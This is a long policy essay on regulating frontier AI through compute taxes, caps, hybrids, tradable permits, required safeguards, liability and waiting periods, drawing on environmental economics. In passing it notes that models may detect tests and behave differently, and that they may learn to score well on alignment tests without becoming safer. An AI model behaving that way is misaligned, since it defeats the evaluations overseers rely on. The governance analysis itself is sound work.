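Pizer (1997), in *Prices vs. Quantities Revisited*, tested a hybrid, a cap with a safety valve, in the same kind of climate simulation as before, using thousands of possible futures. The best hybrid gained only about $2 billion, or 0.5 per cent, more than the best tax. The best hybrid can't do worse than the best tax or the best cap, because a hybrid turns into a tax if the government issues very few permits and into a cap if the valve price is very high. But marginal damage rose so gently in this model that a good tax left little to improve.

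The valve was far more useful when the cap was too strict. Pizer tried holding emissions at their 1990 level from 2010 onwards, with extra permits on sale at various prices:

| Price of an extra permit (per ton of carbon) | Expected gain |
|---|---|
| $20 | $272 billion |
| $50 | $146 billion |
| $100 | −$287 billion |
| $150 | −$739 billion |
| No extra permits | −$3,359 billion |

With the valve set at $100, there was barely a one-in-four chance that the government would sell any extra permits in 2010, yet the valve removed more than 90% of the expected loss. Most of that loss came from a few futures in which the economy grew quickly and the target became extremely expensive. Because of the same risk, the best cap without a valve was so loose that it didn't restrict emissions in more than three-quarters of the futures.

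Pizer also thought a valve would make the policy more credible. Governments will probably relax a strict cap if it proves very expensive, so companies have a reason to make their costs look high, such as by delaying research or keeping old plants running. They gain nothing from this if the price of extra permits is already fixed. A compute cap would face similar pressure, since a government might abandon it if its cost rose to hundreds of billions of dollars. But Pizer could recommend a valve confidently because a few more tons of carbon did little harm in the model. If a little more compute could cause a catastrophe, a government could offer only a small reserve of extra permits.

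### Caps tied to an index

A cap can also adjust to something other than the permit price, such as sales or national income. When the United States phased lead out of petrol, it limited the grams of lead in each gallon, so the total allowed rose and fell with petrol sales. Some countries have similarly set climate targets as emissions per dollar of national income.

Newell and Pizer (2008), in *Indexed Regulation*, found a simple test for whether this is better than a fixed cap. It requires the percentage variation in the index, the percentage variation in the best quantity, and the correlation between them. The index helps if

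variation in index / variation in best quantity < 2 × correlation

approximately. Suppose the best amount of compute typically varies by 10 per cent and has a correlation of 0.8 with the index. An index that also varies by 10 per cent passes the test, because 1 is less than 1.6. One that varies by 30 per cent fails, because it moves the cap much too far, even though it usually moves it in the right direction. Applied to carbon dioxide and national income, the test favoured an index in some countries and a fixed cap in others. A more flexible version moves the cap by only part of the change in the index.

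Larsen and Dean's limit on the share of compute that a company uses to improve capabilities is a cap indexed to the company's total compute. A cap could also be indexed to revenue, but it might then rise just when AI had become more dangerous as well as more valuable. Newell and Pizer note that such a correlation favours a fixed cap. The efficiency of training methods might be a better index, with the cap falling as methods improve. The regulator would have to measure efficiency well, because any error would move the cap too.

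### What happened in Europe

The European Union's carbon market opened in 2005 with too many permits. Prices crashed and critics declared the market a failure, as Christoph recounts in *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*. Regulators then tightened the cap, and the emissions it covers have since fallen by about 47 per cent. Recessions and other climate policies also reduced emissions, so it is unclear how much of the fall the cap caused.

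Karp and Traeger (2021), in *Smart Cap*, blame the low prices largely on unexpected changes in technology and the economy, such as the 2008 recession, which reduced the demand for permits while the supply stayed fixed. Cheap opportunities to cut emissions went unused, and the public lost confidence in the market. The EU later created a market stability reserve, which responds to the surplus and cancels some of the permits that companies have saved. Karp and Traeger call its rules rather complicated. California built a price floor and a price ceiling into its market.

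A compute cap could easily start with the same problem, because the industry grows so fast. Suppose a regulator expects compute to grow 2.6-fold a year and sets the cap for two years from now at 6.8 times today's level. If compute only doubles each year, the cap will be nearly 70 per cent above what companies use, so it won't restrain them. A minimum price for permits would still discourage the least valuable uses.

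Europe had years to correct its loose cap on carbon dioxide, because the gas accumulates and a stricter cap later can make up for the earlier excess. Tightening a cap on compute wouldn't help if the extra compute had already produced a system that people couldn't control.

### A cap that adjusts itself

Karp and Traeger propose a "smart cap" that responds to the permit price without the government having to buy or sell anything. The regulator issues a fixed number of certificates and announces in advance how many units each will allow at every possible market price. It chooses these amounts so that the cost of one more unit always equals the marginal damage.

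In the example with gentle damage, the regulator would issue 100 certificates, and the results would be:

| Shock | Price of a certificate | Units per certificate | Total compute | Cost per unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −50 | $54 million | 0.6 | 60 | $90 million |
| None | $100 million | 1 | 100 | $100 million |
| +50 | $154 million | 1.4 | 140 | $110 million |

These are the best amounts in every case, and the smart cap would also produce the best amount for any shock in between. If damage rose more steeply, by $9 million with each unit instead of $0.25 million, a shock of +50 would raise total compute to only 105 units. As the slope grows without limit, the smart cap approaches an ordinary cap.

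A tax that rose with total emissions could achieve the same result in theory, but companies would have to guess how much everyone else would emit. Under a smart cap, they can infer this from the certificate price. This advantage is smaller when there are only a few companies. A developer with a large share of the certificates might also bid up the price on purpose, since each of its certificates would then allow more compute.

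The regulator also needs to know the damage line in advance, which is the hardest thing to know about AI. If compute tends to be more dangerous when it is more valuable, the best cap responds less to a high certificate price. Karp and Traeger found that a lasting innovation can make an ordinary cap optimal, and that in extreme cases the best price falls as emissions rise.

### Revising the rule

A regulator could also start with an ordinary cap and change it as it learns. Pizer and Prest (2020), in *Prices versus Quantities with Policy Updating*, show that such changes can overturn Weitzman's comparison of slopes if companies can move permits between years. Companies that expect a stricter cap next year also expect permits to become more valuable, so they start saving them before the new cap takes effect.

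Suppose the company in the example has no shock and a cap of 100 units in each of two years. Tests early in the first year show that 60 units a year would be best. It is too late to change the first year's cap, so the regulator announces that the second year's cap will be 20. The company now has 120 units for the two years. It gets the most value from them by spreading them evenly, so it uses 60 in the first year and saves 40 for the second. Under a tax, it would keep using 100 units a year until the new rate began, and might hurry to finish its most dangerous work before then.

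If companies predict the changes correctly and the government always chooses the best policy, a cap of this kind achieves the ideal result and a tax can't. The case for a tax gets stronger when governments choose badly or companies are surprised. The choice then depends on information and expectations instead of slopes. AI may be a hard case, because companies would have to predict how politicians will respond to tests that nobody has run yet.

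Saving permits is also riskier with compute than with carbon. A company that saved half its allowance for four years could use three times its normal amount in the fifth. Algorithmic progress gives it a reason to save. If better methods quadruple what each unit of compute can do in a year, a permit saved for a year allows four times as much work. Karp and Traeger note that Pizer and Prest's regulator can change the rate at which permits carry over. It could, for example, give one of next year's permits for four of this year's. That would cancel the gain from waiting, but the regulator would still need a separate limit on how many permits a company could use at once.

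### A tax below a hard cap

The most detailed hybrid for AI comes from felipecalerof, who combines three restrictions:

1. A hard cap limits the R&D compute that each company can use in a year.
2. A tax applies below the cap. It starts at a level that spares small companies, and its rate rises as a company gets closer to the cap.
3. A separate cap limits the size of any single training run.

The separate cap prevents a company from putting its whole allowance into one model. If final training runs are about 10 per cent of R&D compute, a company without this cap could train a model with roughly ten times as much compute as before and stay within its yearly total. A huge training run is also harder to disguise than many small experiments.

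A safety valve applies the price above the cap, letting companies exceed it. felipecalerof applies the price below the cap, so the tax works like the floor in a collar and suits a cliff for the same reason. In the 200 − q example, suppose the tax starts at 50 units and rises by $2 million with each further unit, and there is a hard cap at 100 units. The company uses 100 units if there is no shock, still 100 after a shock of +50, and about 83 after a shock of −50.

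The tax gradually loses its effect as compute becomes more valuable and companies are willing to pay more. felipecalerof counts this partly as a benefit, because it lets capabilities keep advancing and so reduces the overhang. The overhang is the capability that better chips and methods have made possible but that a restriction has kept from being built. A large overhang makes a cap harder to enforce, because more companies and countries can afford to exceed it and each would gain more by doing so. Capabilities can also jump when the restriction ends.

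For this reason felipecalerof prefers a slowly rising cap over a short pause. Safety work is most useful when AI is close to a dangerous capability but hasn't reached it, because researchers can then study systems much like the dangerous ones. A six-month pause well before that point would delay this critical period without lengthening it, and could shorten it if capabilities were still catching up when the period began. A slowdown that lasts through the period gives researchers more time when they can use it best. It would also give thieves more time to steal a model, so it would be harmful if nobody used the extra time well.

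Governments may be too slow to decide each month how fast the cap should rise. felipecalerof suggests automatic triggers that tighten the rule when a measurement passes a threshold, or a schedule that applies unless the government overrides it. Companies could also earn a higher cap with an approved safety case, a documented argument that they can manage faster progress.

A cap on each company restrains only the leaders. Their rivals can catch up, which leaves more companies close to the danger, and published research may keep the whole field advancing. felipecalerof accepts that a cap on the industry's total might also be needed.

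### Trading compute permits

Regulators who set an industry-wide cap would have to decide whether companies should be able to trade their shares of it. Bornstein and Bedi's *AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026) proposes such a system, though for other reasons. They want to reduce the energy that AI uses when it serves customers, and to let academics and small companies make money from being efficient.

That goal can conflict with preventing a catastrophe. Bornstein and Bedi argue that limiting compute encourages efficiency, citing the Chinese developer DeepSeek, which found ways to match leading models at a fraction of the cost after American export controls made the best chips scarce. But if a permit system rewarded more efficient methods, the same cap would gradually allow more capable models. Spreading AI development among more companies could prevent a few from gaining too much power, but it would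 also increase the number that could make a fatal mistake.

Christoph ties permits more directly to the danger. The regulator would cap the compute available for high-stakes training runs, and independent evaluators would give each developer a risk multiplier. A run using 10 units of compute would need 5 permits at a multiplier of 0.5 and 20 at a multiplier of 2, so developers could save money by improving their safeguards. Random audits and rising penalties would enforce the system.

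This is a modern form of Crocker's trading ratios, and it means the cap no longer fixes total compute. If every developer earned a multiplier of 0.5, total compute could be twice the number of permits. That would be harmless if the multipliers were right, but an evaluator who was too generous would loosen the cap for the whole industry. Christoph compares the multipliers to the risk weights that determine how much capital a bank must hold, and admits that companies could game them or split their training runs to stay below the threshold. Christoph also accepts that compute isn't the same as harm and presents permits as one layer among several.

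Without accurate multipliers, trading can do more harm than good. Suppose a careful developer and a reckless one each have 50 permits, one per unit of compute. One more unit is worth $50 million to the careful developer and $70 million to the reckless one, and for both the value falls by $1 million with each further unit. The careful developer sells ten permits to the reckless one, and the two companies gain $100 million between them. If a unit of compute causes $15 million more expected harm in the reckless company's hands, the trade adds $150 million of expected harm, which is $50 million more than the companies gain.

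An accurate multiplier would prevent that trade, but a ratio can't account for a threshold within each company. Five developers with 20 units of compute each might all be safe, while one developer with 60 units might build something catastrophic. One developer's compute would then be an imperfect substitute for another's, in Williams's sense. Trading would let one company collect enough permits to cross the threshold while the total stayed within the cap. felipecalerof's limit on single training runs would help, as would a limit on how many permits a company can use in a year.

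The gains from trading are also likely to be small. In the earlier example of five firms, trading is worth $1.6 million more than fixed quotas if the firms' shocks are unrelated, but only $0.16 million more if the shocks have a correlation of 0.9. Shocks to frontier developers are probably closer to the highly correlated case.

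## When are required safeguards better than a tax or a cap?

Taxes, caps and mixtures of the two reduce danger mainly by reducing how much AI companies build. A government could instead let companies build as much as they like but require them to build it safely. Most existing law on catastrophic AI risk takes this approach, although so far it mainly requires companies to describe their safeguards.

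### Naming the safeguard or setting the result

A law can require specific safeguards. For example, it could require a developer to keep its model weights on restricted computers, test whether each model can help someone make biological weapons, or monitor the AI agents that work inside the company. Economists call this a design standard. A performance standard, in the strict sense, sets an outcome, such as a maximum chance of disaster, and lets the developer decide how to achieve it.

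*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an American proposal, combines the two. Government agencies would define hazard levels for AI and list the safeguards each level requires, much like the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. The agencies would have six months to publish the scale.

A specific safeguard is usually easier to check than an outcome. At Weitzman's open-pit mine, an inspector could see the anti-pollution equipment but couldn't measure the seepage. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes a rule that would be about as simple to enforce. Before using a new version of a model for anything except safety testing, a company would send an auditor a hash (a short fingerprint computed from the exact weights) and then wait a fixed number of days, perhaps ten at first and 90 later. The auditor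 would need to know which versions the staff were using, but wouldn't have to classify every job on the company's chips, as an audit of R&D compute requires.

Engineers know whether the mine's equipment stops the pollution, but an AI developer can complete every test on a list and still have a dangerous model, either because the model detected the tests and behaved differently or because the list left out the relevant danger.

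### What a standard wastes

Economists have two main complaints about standards. One is that standards ignore differences in cost between companies. Suppose two companies each cause $1 billion of expected harm, which a certain safeguard would prevent. The safeguard would cost the first company $200 million and the second $1.5 billion. Requiring both to install it would cost $1.7 billion and prevent $2 billion of harm, a gain of $300 million. If each company instead had to pay for the harm it caused, only the first would install the safeguard, and the gain would be $800 million.

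Requiring an outcome wastes less than requiring a specific safeguard. If the second company could prevent the same harm another way for $400 million, an outcome standard would let it do so, and the gain would rise to $1.4 billion.

The other complaint about required safeguards is that a company that meets the standard pays nothing for the harm that remains, so it carries on with the activity even when that harm is greater than the benefit. How much this matters depends on how much harm is left.

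### Less compute or safer compute

In the graph from the first section, the value to the company of one more unit of compute fell from close to $100 million for the first unit to nothing for the hundredth. Suppose each unit causes $60 million of expected harm, and a set of safeguards costs $500 million and cuts this harm by 90 per cent.

| Rule | Units of compute | Company's gain, before any tax | Expected harm | Net gain |
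|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | $5 billion | $6 billion | −$1 billion |
| Best cap, or a tax of $60 million a unit | 40 | $3.2 billion | $2.4 billion | $0.8 billion |
| Cap that cuts harm by 90 per cent | 10 | $0.95 billion | $0.6 billion | $0.35 billion |
| Required safeguards | 100 | $4.5 billion | $0.6 billion | $3.9 billion |

To cut the harm by 90 per cent through reducing compute alone, the company has to give up about $4 billion, whereas the safeguards achieve the same cut for $500 million. Reducing activity is an expensive way to reduce risk when the danger of each unit of activity can vary far more than the amount of activity. Larsen and Dean's strict plan would reduce the compute a company uses for capabilities to a little under a quarter of its earlier level. If careful and careless developers differ tenfold in the danger of each unit, safeguards could reduce risk by more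 than that cut in compute would.

Some evidence suggests that companies could become safer without doing less. Anthropic has postponed the pre-training of its next model, the first stage of building it, by at least six weeks. Its CEO, Dario Amodei, said the delay helped the company find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026). The number doesn't show how serious the issues were, but with so many left to fix, the company still had ordinary precautions it could take.

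The result in the example depends on how well the safeguards work. The next table also shows the effect of adding a tax equal to the remaining harm from each unit.

| Share of harm prevented | Net gain from safeguards alone | Net gain from safeguards and the tax |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | $3.9 billion | $3.92 billion |
| 50% | $1.5 billion | $1.95 billion |
| 20% | −$0.3 billion | $0.85 billion |

The tax adds a benefit of h²/(2b), where h is the remaining harm per unit and b is the slope of the private benefit. When the safeguards prevent 90 per cent of the harm, h is $6 million and the tax hardly matters. When they prevent 20 per cent, h is $48 million, and leaving the amount of compute unrestricted is a serious mistake. Safeguards alone do better than the best cap only if they prevent more than about 38 per cent of the harm, so a regulator would need a rough idea of how well the safeguards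 work before relying on them.

### Before the harm or after it

Required safeguards apply before any harm occurs, whereas liability applies afterwards. Steven Shavell's *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984) gives four considerations for choosing between them. Two usually favour liability, because companies tend to know more about their own activities than a regulator does, and because courts are needed only when somebody suffers harm, while inspectors have to check everyone. The other two favour regulation, because a company may be unable to pay for the harm it causes and may escape being sued.

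Catastrophic AI risk is an extreme case of both reasons for regulation. But developers still know more than the regulator, so the regulator has to obtain that knowledge. This is why many proposals put outside examiners inside the companies.

Shavell thought it was often best to use required safeguards and liability together. A single standard has to cover companies that differ, so it will be too strict for some and too lenient for others. If companies also face liability, the regulator can set a lower standard as a minimum, and companies whose activities are unusually dangerous still have a reason to do more.

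In a passage quoted in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Amodei similarly says that complying with a safety law shouldn't protect a company from lawsuits, and that liability shouldn't replace the law. But he would keep the usual test of reasonable care, whereas under Weil's strict liability even a careful developer would have to pay damages.

### What the laws require now

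The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, gives developers a voluntary way to comply with the AI Act. Its safety chapter covers models with systemic risk. A developer that signs it agrees to write a safety framework, define the level of risk it will accept, and proceed only if a model's risks are within that level. It must always consider four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. It also sends the EU's AI Office a report before releasing the model and normally brings in outside evaluators.

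California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. All frontier developers, large or small, must also publish a report with each new frontier model and tell the state about critical safety incidents. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, imposes similar duties and gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) explains that the law counts a risk as catastrophic if a model could materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than fifty people or causes more than $1 billion of property damage. The model would have to do this by giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, by committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping control.

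New York's fines go up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). The law's revenue threshold for a large developer is $500 million, so a $1 million fine is less than 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for a company above it. The fine may still matter because of the publicity, but it is far below the expected cost of a catastrophe.

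These laws require a company to have a safety plan, or framework, but don't specify how safe it must make the company's models. A law that makes a company follow its own framework can be no more precise than the framework, and companies have written vague ones. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored developers' published frameworks, and all of them got less than 25 per cent for defining how much risk they would tolerate. Many used terms such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition. Most also scored near zero on commitments to look for unknown dangers.

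CFG's *Establishing AI risk thresholds* points out that in other dangerous industries, a government agency commonly decides how much risk is acceptable and the developer has to show that its product meets the limit. Anthropic supported the state laws but now wants governments to do more, and its *Policy on the AI Exponential* describes transparency alone as no longer sufficient.

### A waiting period and a power to refuse

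Amodei's November 2026 outline for legislation goes much further than the state laws. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, quotes most of its main provisions:

1. A company would assess the risks each time it began training a new frontier model or using one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies, or testers they license, would test frontier models.
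3. Outside evaluators would work inside each company with roughly the access of an employee.
4. The government could block a release, a training run or internal use if the risk to the public was unacceptable.
5. A company would have to wait, at first for perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much more capable model to improve future ones.

Amodei had also considered a cap on the compute that companies use for capabilities research. According to Parekh's newsletter *AI* (2026), he now prefers a standard that blocks models that reach certain capabilities without matching improvements in safety, because this rewards companies for making models safer. Parekh compares this standard to a licence to train.

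The waiting period is the easiest of these provisions to turn into a pass-or-fail test. Like the nine-month rule from Lifland and colleagues, it would stop a new model from immediately speeding up work on the next one. Using a forecasting model, Lifland estimated that a wait of 60 to 90 days, imposed from January 2027, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all office work by 3.5 to 5 months. These are middle estimates from wide ranges, and they rest on Lifland's generous assumption that the wait applies to every small improvement.

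Under Amodei's wording, the wait would apply only to models with "significantly greater capabilities", so a company might avoid it by improving its models in small steps. annawang's version would prevent this by comparing each new model with the last one that completed its wait. It would also bar all internal use except safety testing. The wait Anthropic has adopted for itself bars only work on capabilities, so someone has to decide what counts as such work.

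Anthropic's own wait is 14 days, much shorter than the one Amodei recommends for the law. Lifland estimates that 14-day waits would delay the same two milestones by about two and four weeks. The six-week postponement of pre-training would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because research continues in the meantime. A company that waits alone risks falling behind its rivals, which is a reason to put the longer wait in a law that binds every company.

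### One per cent a month

Lifland and colleagues give the example of limiting existential risk, the chance of human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster, to 1 per cent per month. This limit sets an outcome directly, and outside assessors judge whether it is met.

| Rule | Who decides how much risk is acceptable? | Who checks? | Can the government stop a model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code | The developer | Outside evaluators and the AI Office | Yes, by restricting or recalling it |
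| California and New York laws | The developer | Mostly the developer | No |
| Amodei's outline | The government | Agencies, licensed testers and evaluators inside the company | Yes, including during training |
| 1 per cent limit | The law | Outside assessors | Yes, if the estimate is too high |

The limit of one per cent a month was only an illustration, and it would be very loose. If five companies each stayed exactly at it for a year and their risks were independent, the chance of at least one disaster would be 45 per cent. If the disaster were extinction, and each life were valued at the $10 million that American regulators use, each company would cause $800 trillion of expected harm a month, several times what the world produces in a year, and pay nothing for it. The economists' complaint about the harm that remains therefore applies even to a rule that sounds strict.

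The limit is also partly a cap, because it covers the company's total risk. In the earlier example, a limit of $600 million of expected harm would allow 10 units of compute without safeguards and 100 with them. A company could comply by making each unit safer, using fewer units, or both. Such a limit is better than a cap on compute if the estimate of risk is accurate.

Assessors would probably judge whether a company had met the limit by using a safety case, the developer's documented argument that its system is safe enough. Britain's nuclear industry introduced formal safety cases in 1965. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) argues that setting out each step of the argument helps others find the weak ones. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documents before any frontier run of reinforcement learning (training by trial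 and error) continues. But it treats a full safety case as a goal, because each new level of capability can bring unexpected behaviour.

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) doubts that anyone can yet measure the risk of losing control of AI. Companies publish scores on alignment tests, but training may have taught the models to do well on those tests without making them safer. Even a limit on the next few months' risk is hard to check, because nobody knows whether AI research by AI systems will suddenly produce something far more capable. Cotra, a researcher at METR, wants companies and outside investigators to produce much more evidence first.

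Only some of the missing knowledge is scientific. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) separates problems on which experts disagree, problems that don't fit established methods, and problems on which experts agree but companies haven't acted. A law could immediately require companies to act on the last group. For the other two, it could require research but couldn't guarantee that the research would find an answer.

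The choice of assessor matters more when the science is weak. Suppose each assessor independently has a 20 per cent chance of wrongly passing an unsafe model. A company that can try five assessors and use the most favourable report then has a 67 per cent chance of getting the model passed. Anthropic's June 2026 proposal would prevent this by rating assessors and assigning them to companies, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*.

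Cotra proposes publishing the evidence so that other scientists can judge the evaluators as well as the companies. New York's incident reports won't help much, because the law exempts them from public-records requests. The institutions needed for a full system of assessment don't exist yet either. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Markup Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), which reviews OpenAI's proposal for regulation, found that the proposal was much more specific about overriding state laws than about the measurements, thresholds and assessors on which the rest would depend.

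### When nobody can pass

If no known safeguard brings a model's risk below the legal limit, the standard becomes a cap of zero on that kind of model. Suppose a training run carries a 2 per cent chance of disaster and the limit is 1 per cent. If the developer can't reduce the danger and half a run would achieve nothing, it has to abandon the run. A law that names specific safeguards can instead be too lenient, because a company can install everything on the list and carry on even if its model is still too dangerous.

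A ban, or a cap of zero, may be the right policy. In the example, the best amount of compute would be zero if each unit caused more than $100 million of expected harm and nobody could make it safer. But a ban costs the company $5 billion, while the best cap in the original example costs it $1.8 billion, so the company has much more reason to dispute the test. The assessor also has less room for compromise, since it can only pass the model or stop it.

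Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, expects assessors to give way to heavy pressure to let development continue. Nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a convincing case that a model capable of being dangerous is safe, so assessors would rely on disputed judgements, and companies would probably go on taking the same risks with official approval. Westover also thinks safety cases could instead hold back AI for too long.

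A rule that blocks only dangerous deployments could also act too late. Westover compares it to driving towards a cliff and planning to brake near the edge, with brakes that may be weaker than the driver thinks. Thieves could steal a developer's methods before the developer had built anything that failed the test. Amodei's outline partly meets these objections because it covers security, training and internal use. Someone would still have to judge when a model's safeguards match its capabilities.

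For now, Westover would rather use rules that don't require a safety case. Governments could make companies wait six months before using a new model for AI research, or ban them from using any model made after January 2026 for it. They could also limit the compute that companies use for AI research to 10 per cent of its level at the end of 2026, or to zero. People could use the delay to develop better ways of estimating the chance of disaster.

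## Which instrument leads firms to make AI safer?

A slowdown reduces the danger only if somebody uses the time to make AI safer. Taxes and caps affect what companies choose to research as well as how much they build. Economists have studied this effect for pollution since the 1970s, but their results only partly apply to AI.

### The reward for a cleaner method

A company that pays a pollution tax saves money on every unit it cuts, so it gains a lot from a cheaper way of cutting. Under a cap, the first company to adopt the method gains just as much. But as others adopt it, they need fewer permits, so the permit price falls and the method is worth less to the companies that haven't adopted it.

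Suppose many identical companies each emit 100 units, and each unit a company cuts costs it $1 more than the one before. A tax of $20 a unit leads each company to cut 20 units, and so does a cap that leaves 80 permits for each company. A new method then halves the cost of every cut. The table shows what the method saves each company, before the cost of installing it.

| | Tax | Auctioned permits | Free permits |
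|---|---|---|---|
| Saving per company if the whole industry adopts | $200 | $900 | $100 |
| Saving for the last company to adopt | $200 | $50 | $50 |

In 1989 Scott Milliman and Raymond Prince ranked the instruments by the first row, with auctioned permits best, then taxes, then free permits. Auctioned permits come first because the method halves the permit price and every company still buys 80 permits. But a company gets the cheaper permits whether or not it adopts the method, so the lower price gives it no reason to adopt. Requate and Unold (2003), in *Environmental policy incentives to adopt advanced abatement technology*, corrected the ranking by counting only what a company gains from its own decision to adopt, as in the second row. By that measure, the tax gives the strongest incentive, and auctioned and free permits give equal incentives.

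If the method costs $100 to install, every company adopts it under the tax, but only about 41 per cent do under the cap. By that point the permit price has fallen to about $14, so the remaining companies would rather buy permits.

If each cut in pollution makes the remaining pollution much less harmful, it may be best for only some companies to pay for new equipment that reduces it. Requate (2005), in *Dynamic incentives by environmental policy instruments*, explains that a tax set before the equipment existed can then lead too many companies to adopt it, while a cap leads too few to do so.

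### Copying, steepness and revision

The choice of instrument also affects how much research goes into new methods. *Instrument Choice for Environmental Protection When Technological Innovation is Endogenous* (Fischer, Parry and Pizer, 1998) models one company that does the research and licenses the result to the others, which can use an inferior copy instead. In the main example, which has 100 companies and constant marginal damage, the innovator does less than 60 per cent as much research under either kind of permit as under a tax if nobody can copy the method. If a copy captures about three-quarters of the improvement or more, the innovator earns little from licences. Auctioned permits then do best, because the innovator still gains from cheaper permits for its own emissions.

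When damage is steeper than the cost of cutting, permits usually do better, because a discovery moves the cost line much as a surprise does in Weitzman's comparison. When there are few companies, an innovator that buys a large share of the permits may do too much research because it gains so much from a lower permit price. In one such run, auctioned permits led to almost six times the best amount of research. Fischer and colleagues conclude that no instrument is best in general, and that the choice matters mainly when innovation cuts costs by 10 per cent or more before the regulator next revises the rule.

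If the regulator resets the rule after each discovery so that the price again matches marginal damage, a tax and auctioned permits give the same result. But companies may anticipate the new rule. Requate describes a model by Gersbach and Glazer in which companies refuse to invest because they know that the regulator won't impose a strict limit on an industry without the equipment to meet it. A frontier developer might similarly neglect a safety method if proving that it worked would make it compulsory. Requate's own work favours having the regulator announce different tax rates for success and failure before the research begins.

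Even when a tax and a cap lead to the same research, they can divide the gains differently. *Regulatory Choice with Pollution and Innovation* (Kolstad, 2012) models an outside inventor who keeps the whole gain under a cap but shares it with the polluters under a tax.

Frontier AI has only a handful of developers and their methods spread quickly, so it looks most like the cases with few companies and easy copying. On this theory, auctioned permits would encourage the most research, and perhaps too much, though for AI it might be the wrong research.

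### Saving compute or reducing risk

A method that lets a power station burn less coal reduces the harm it does, but one that lets an AI developer use less compute may increase the harm, because the developer can use the saved compute to build a more capable model for the same tax or under the same cap.

In the graph from the first section, the best rule was a tax of $60 million a unit or a cap of 40 units. Suppose a company can pursue one of two discoveries. The first makes each unit of compute do the work of 1.25 units, and the second halves the danger of every unit. If benefit and danger both depend on the work done, the results are:

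| | More efficient compute | Safer compute |
|---|---|---|
| Company's gain under the cap | $550 million | None |
| Company's gain under the tax | $552 million | None |
| Change in expected harm under the cap | +$650 million | −$800 million |
| Change in expected harm under the tax | +$792 million | −$800 million |

Under both instruments, a company gains from the discovery that makes the world more dangerous but not from the one that makes it safer. This is a larger problem than the usual question of which instrument encourages more innovation. To fix it, the charge would have to fall when a company showed that its AI had become safer. If the regulator halved the tax rate for halving the danger, the safety discovery would save the company at least $1.2 billion. The rate would also have to rise when each unit of compute could do more, or the company would still profit from the dangerous discovery.

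Bornstein and Bedi prove that companies use fewer FLOP under their permit scheme than without it, but that doesn't make the resulting models safer. A tax might not even lead to efficiency. Faivre and Cen warn that companies may restructure to avoid it, or treat it as a fee and carry on as before.

A cap might slow the search for efficient methods by leaving less compute for experiments. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) tested this by listing past innovations and estimating how many would have been possible under caps of various sizes. It concluded that caps alone are unlikely to slow progress dramatically. felipecalerof points out that some methods are useful only in large models. Reasoning, for example, wouldn't have worked in a model as small as GPT-2, however many experiments researchers had run. A tight cap might therefore block some major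 advances while smaller improvements continued.

### What dearer compute does to a race

AI companies have some reason to invest in safety even without regulation. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) considers businesses that build products on one provider's model. They bear some of the cost when the model fails, so they pay more for a safer one. Competition among these businesses generally raises the provider's investment in safety, but competition among AI developers can lower it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that a company that delays a release for more testing may lose customers to a less cautious rival.

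Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, modelled how the price of compute affects such a race. Each developer buys compute and divides it between performance (X<sub>p</sub>) and safety (X<sub>s</sub>). Some of the letters have new meanings here:

performance: p = B·X<sub>p</sub><sup>β</sup>

safety: s = A·X<sub>s</sub><sup>α</sup> / p<sup>θ</sup>

The exponents α and β measure how strongly safety and performance respond to compute, and θ measures how much harder it gets to make a system safe as its performance rises. A and B are constants. Safety, s, is the odds that a developer avoids causing a disaster, so if s is 9, the developer has a 10 per cent chance of causing one. A developer's chance of winning is its share of total performance. If any developer causes a disaster, nobody wins and everyone bears a loss.

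When developers are identical, dearer compute makes a disaster less likely only if

θ > α/β

Suppose a higher price leads every developer to halve both kinds of compute. Less safety compute makes a disaster more likely, while lower performance makes it less likely. These two effects together multiply s by (½)<sup>α − θβ</sup>. If α and β are both 0.5 and the chance of a disaster from each developer starts at 10 per cent, it falls to 8.5 per cent when θ is 1.5 but rises to 11.7 per cent when θ is 0.5.

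A general compute tax could backfire because it also makes safety research more expensive. Exempting safety research would help, but auditors would then have to decide what counts as safety research. Such judgments are the weak point of every rule that depends on how a company uses its chips.

Nobody knows whether θ is above α/β for frontier AI. Jensen and colleagues cite research from 2022 in which models became more helpful and less harmful at similar rates as they grew, which could be a case where cheaper compute improves safety. But that research measured how chatbots answered people. Keeping control of a system that can outwit its supervisors may get harder much faster as performance rises, and more expensive compute would then be more likely to improve safety. The condition itself is also uncertain, because Jensen and colleagues solved the model by computer for many sets of values but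 didn't prove the condition for all of them.

They also looked at giving one developer cheaper compute. If the discount is big enough, rivals can't compete and the favoured developer can afford to be very safe. A smaller discount can make a disaster more likely unless θ is low. The reason is much the same as for a general fall in price: the extra performance makes the system harder to make safe, and the extra safety compute doesn't offset this.

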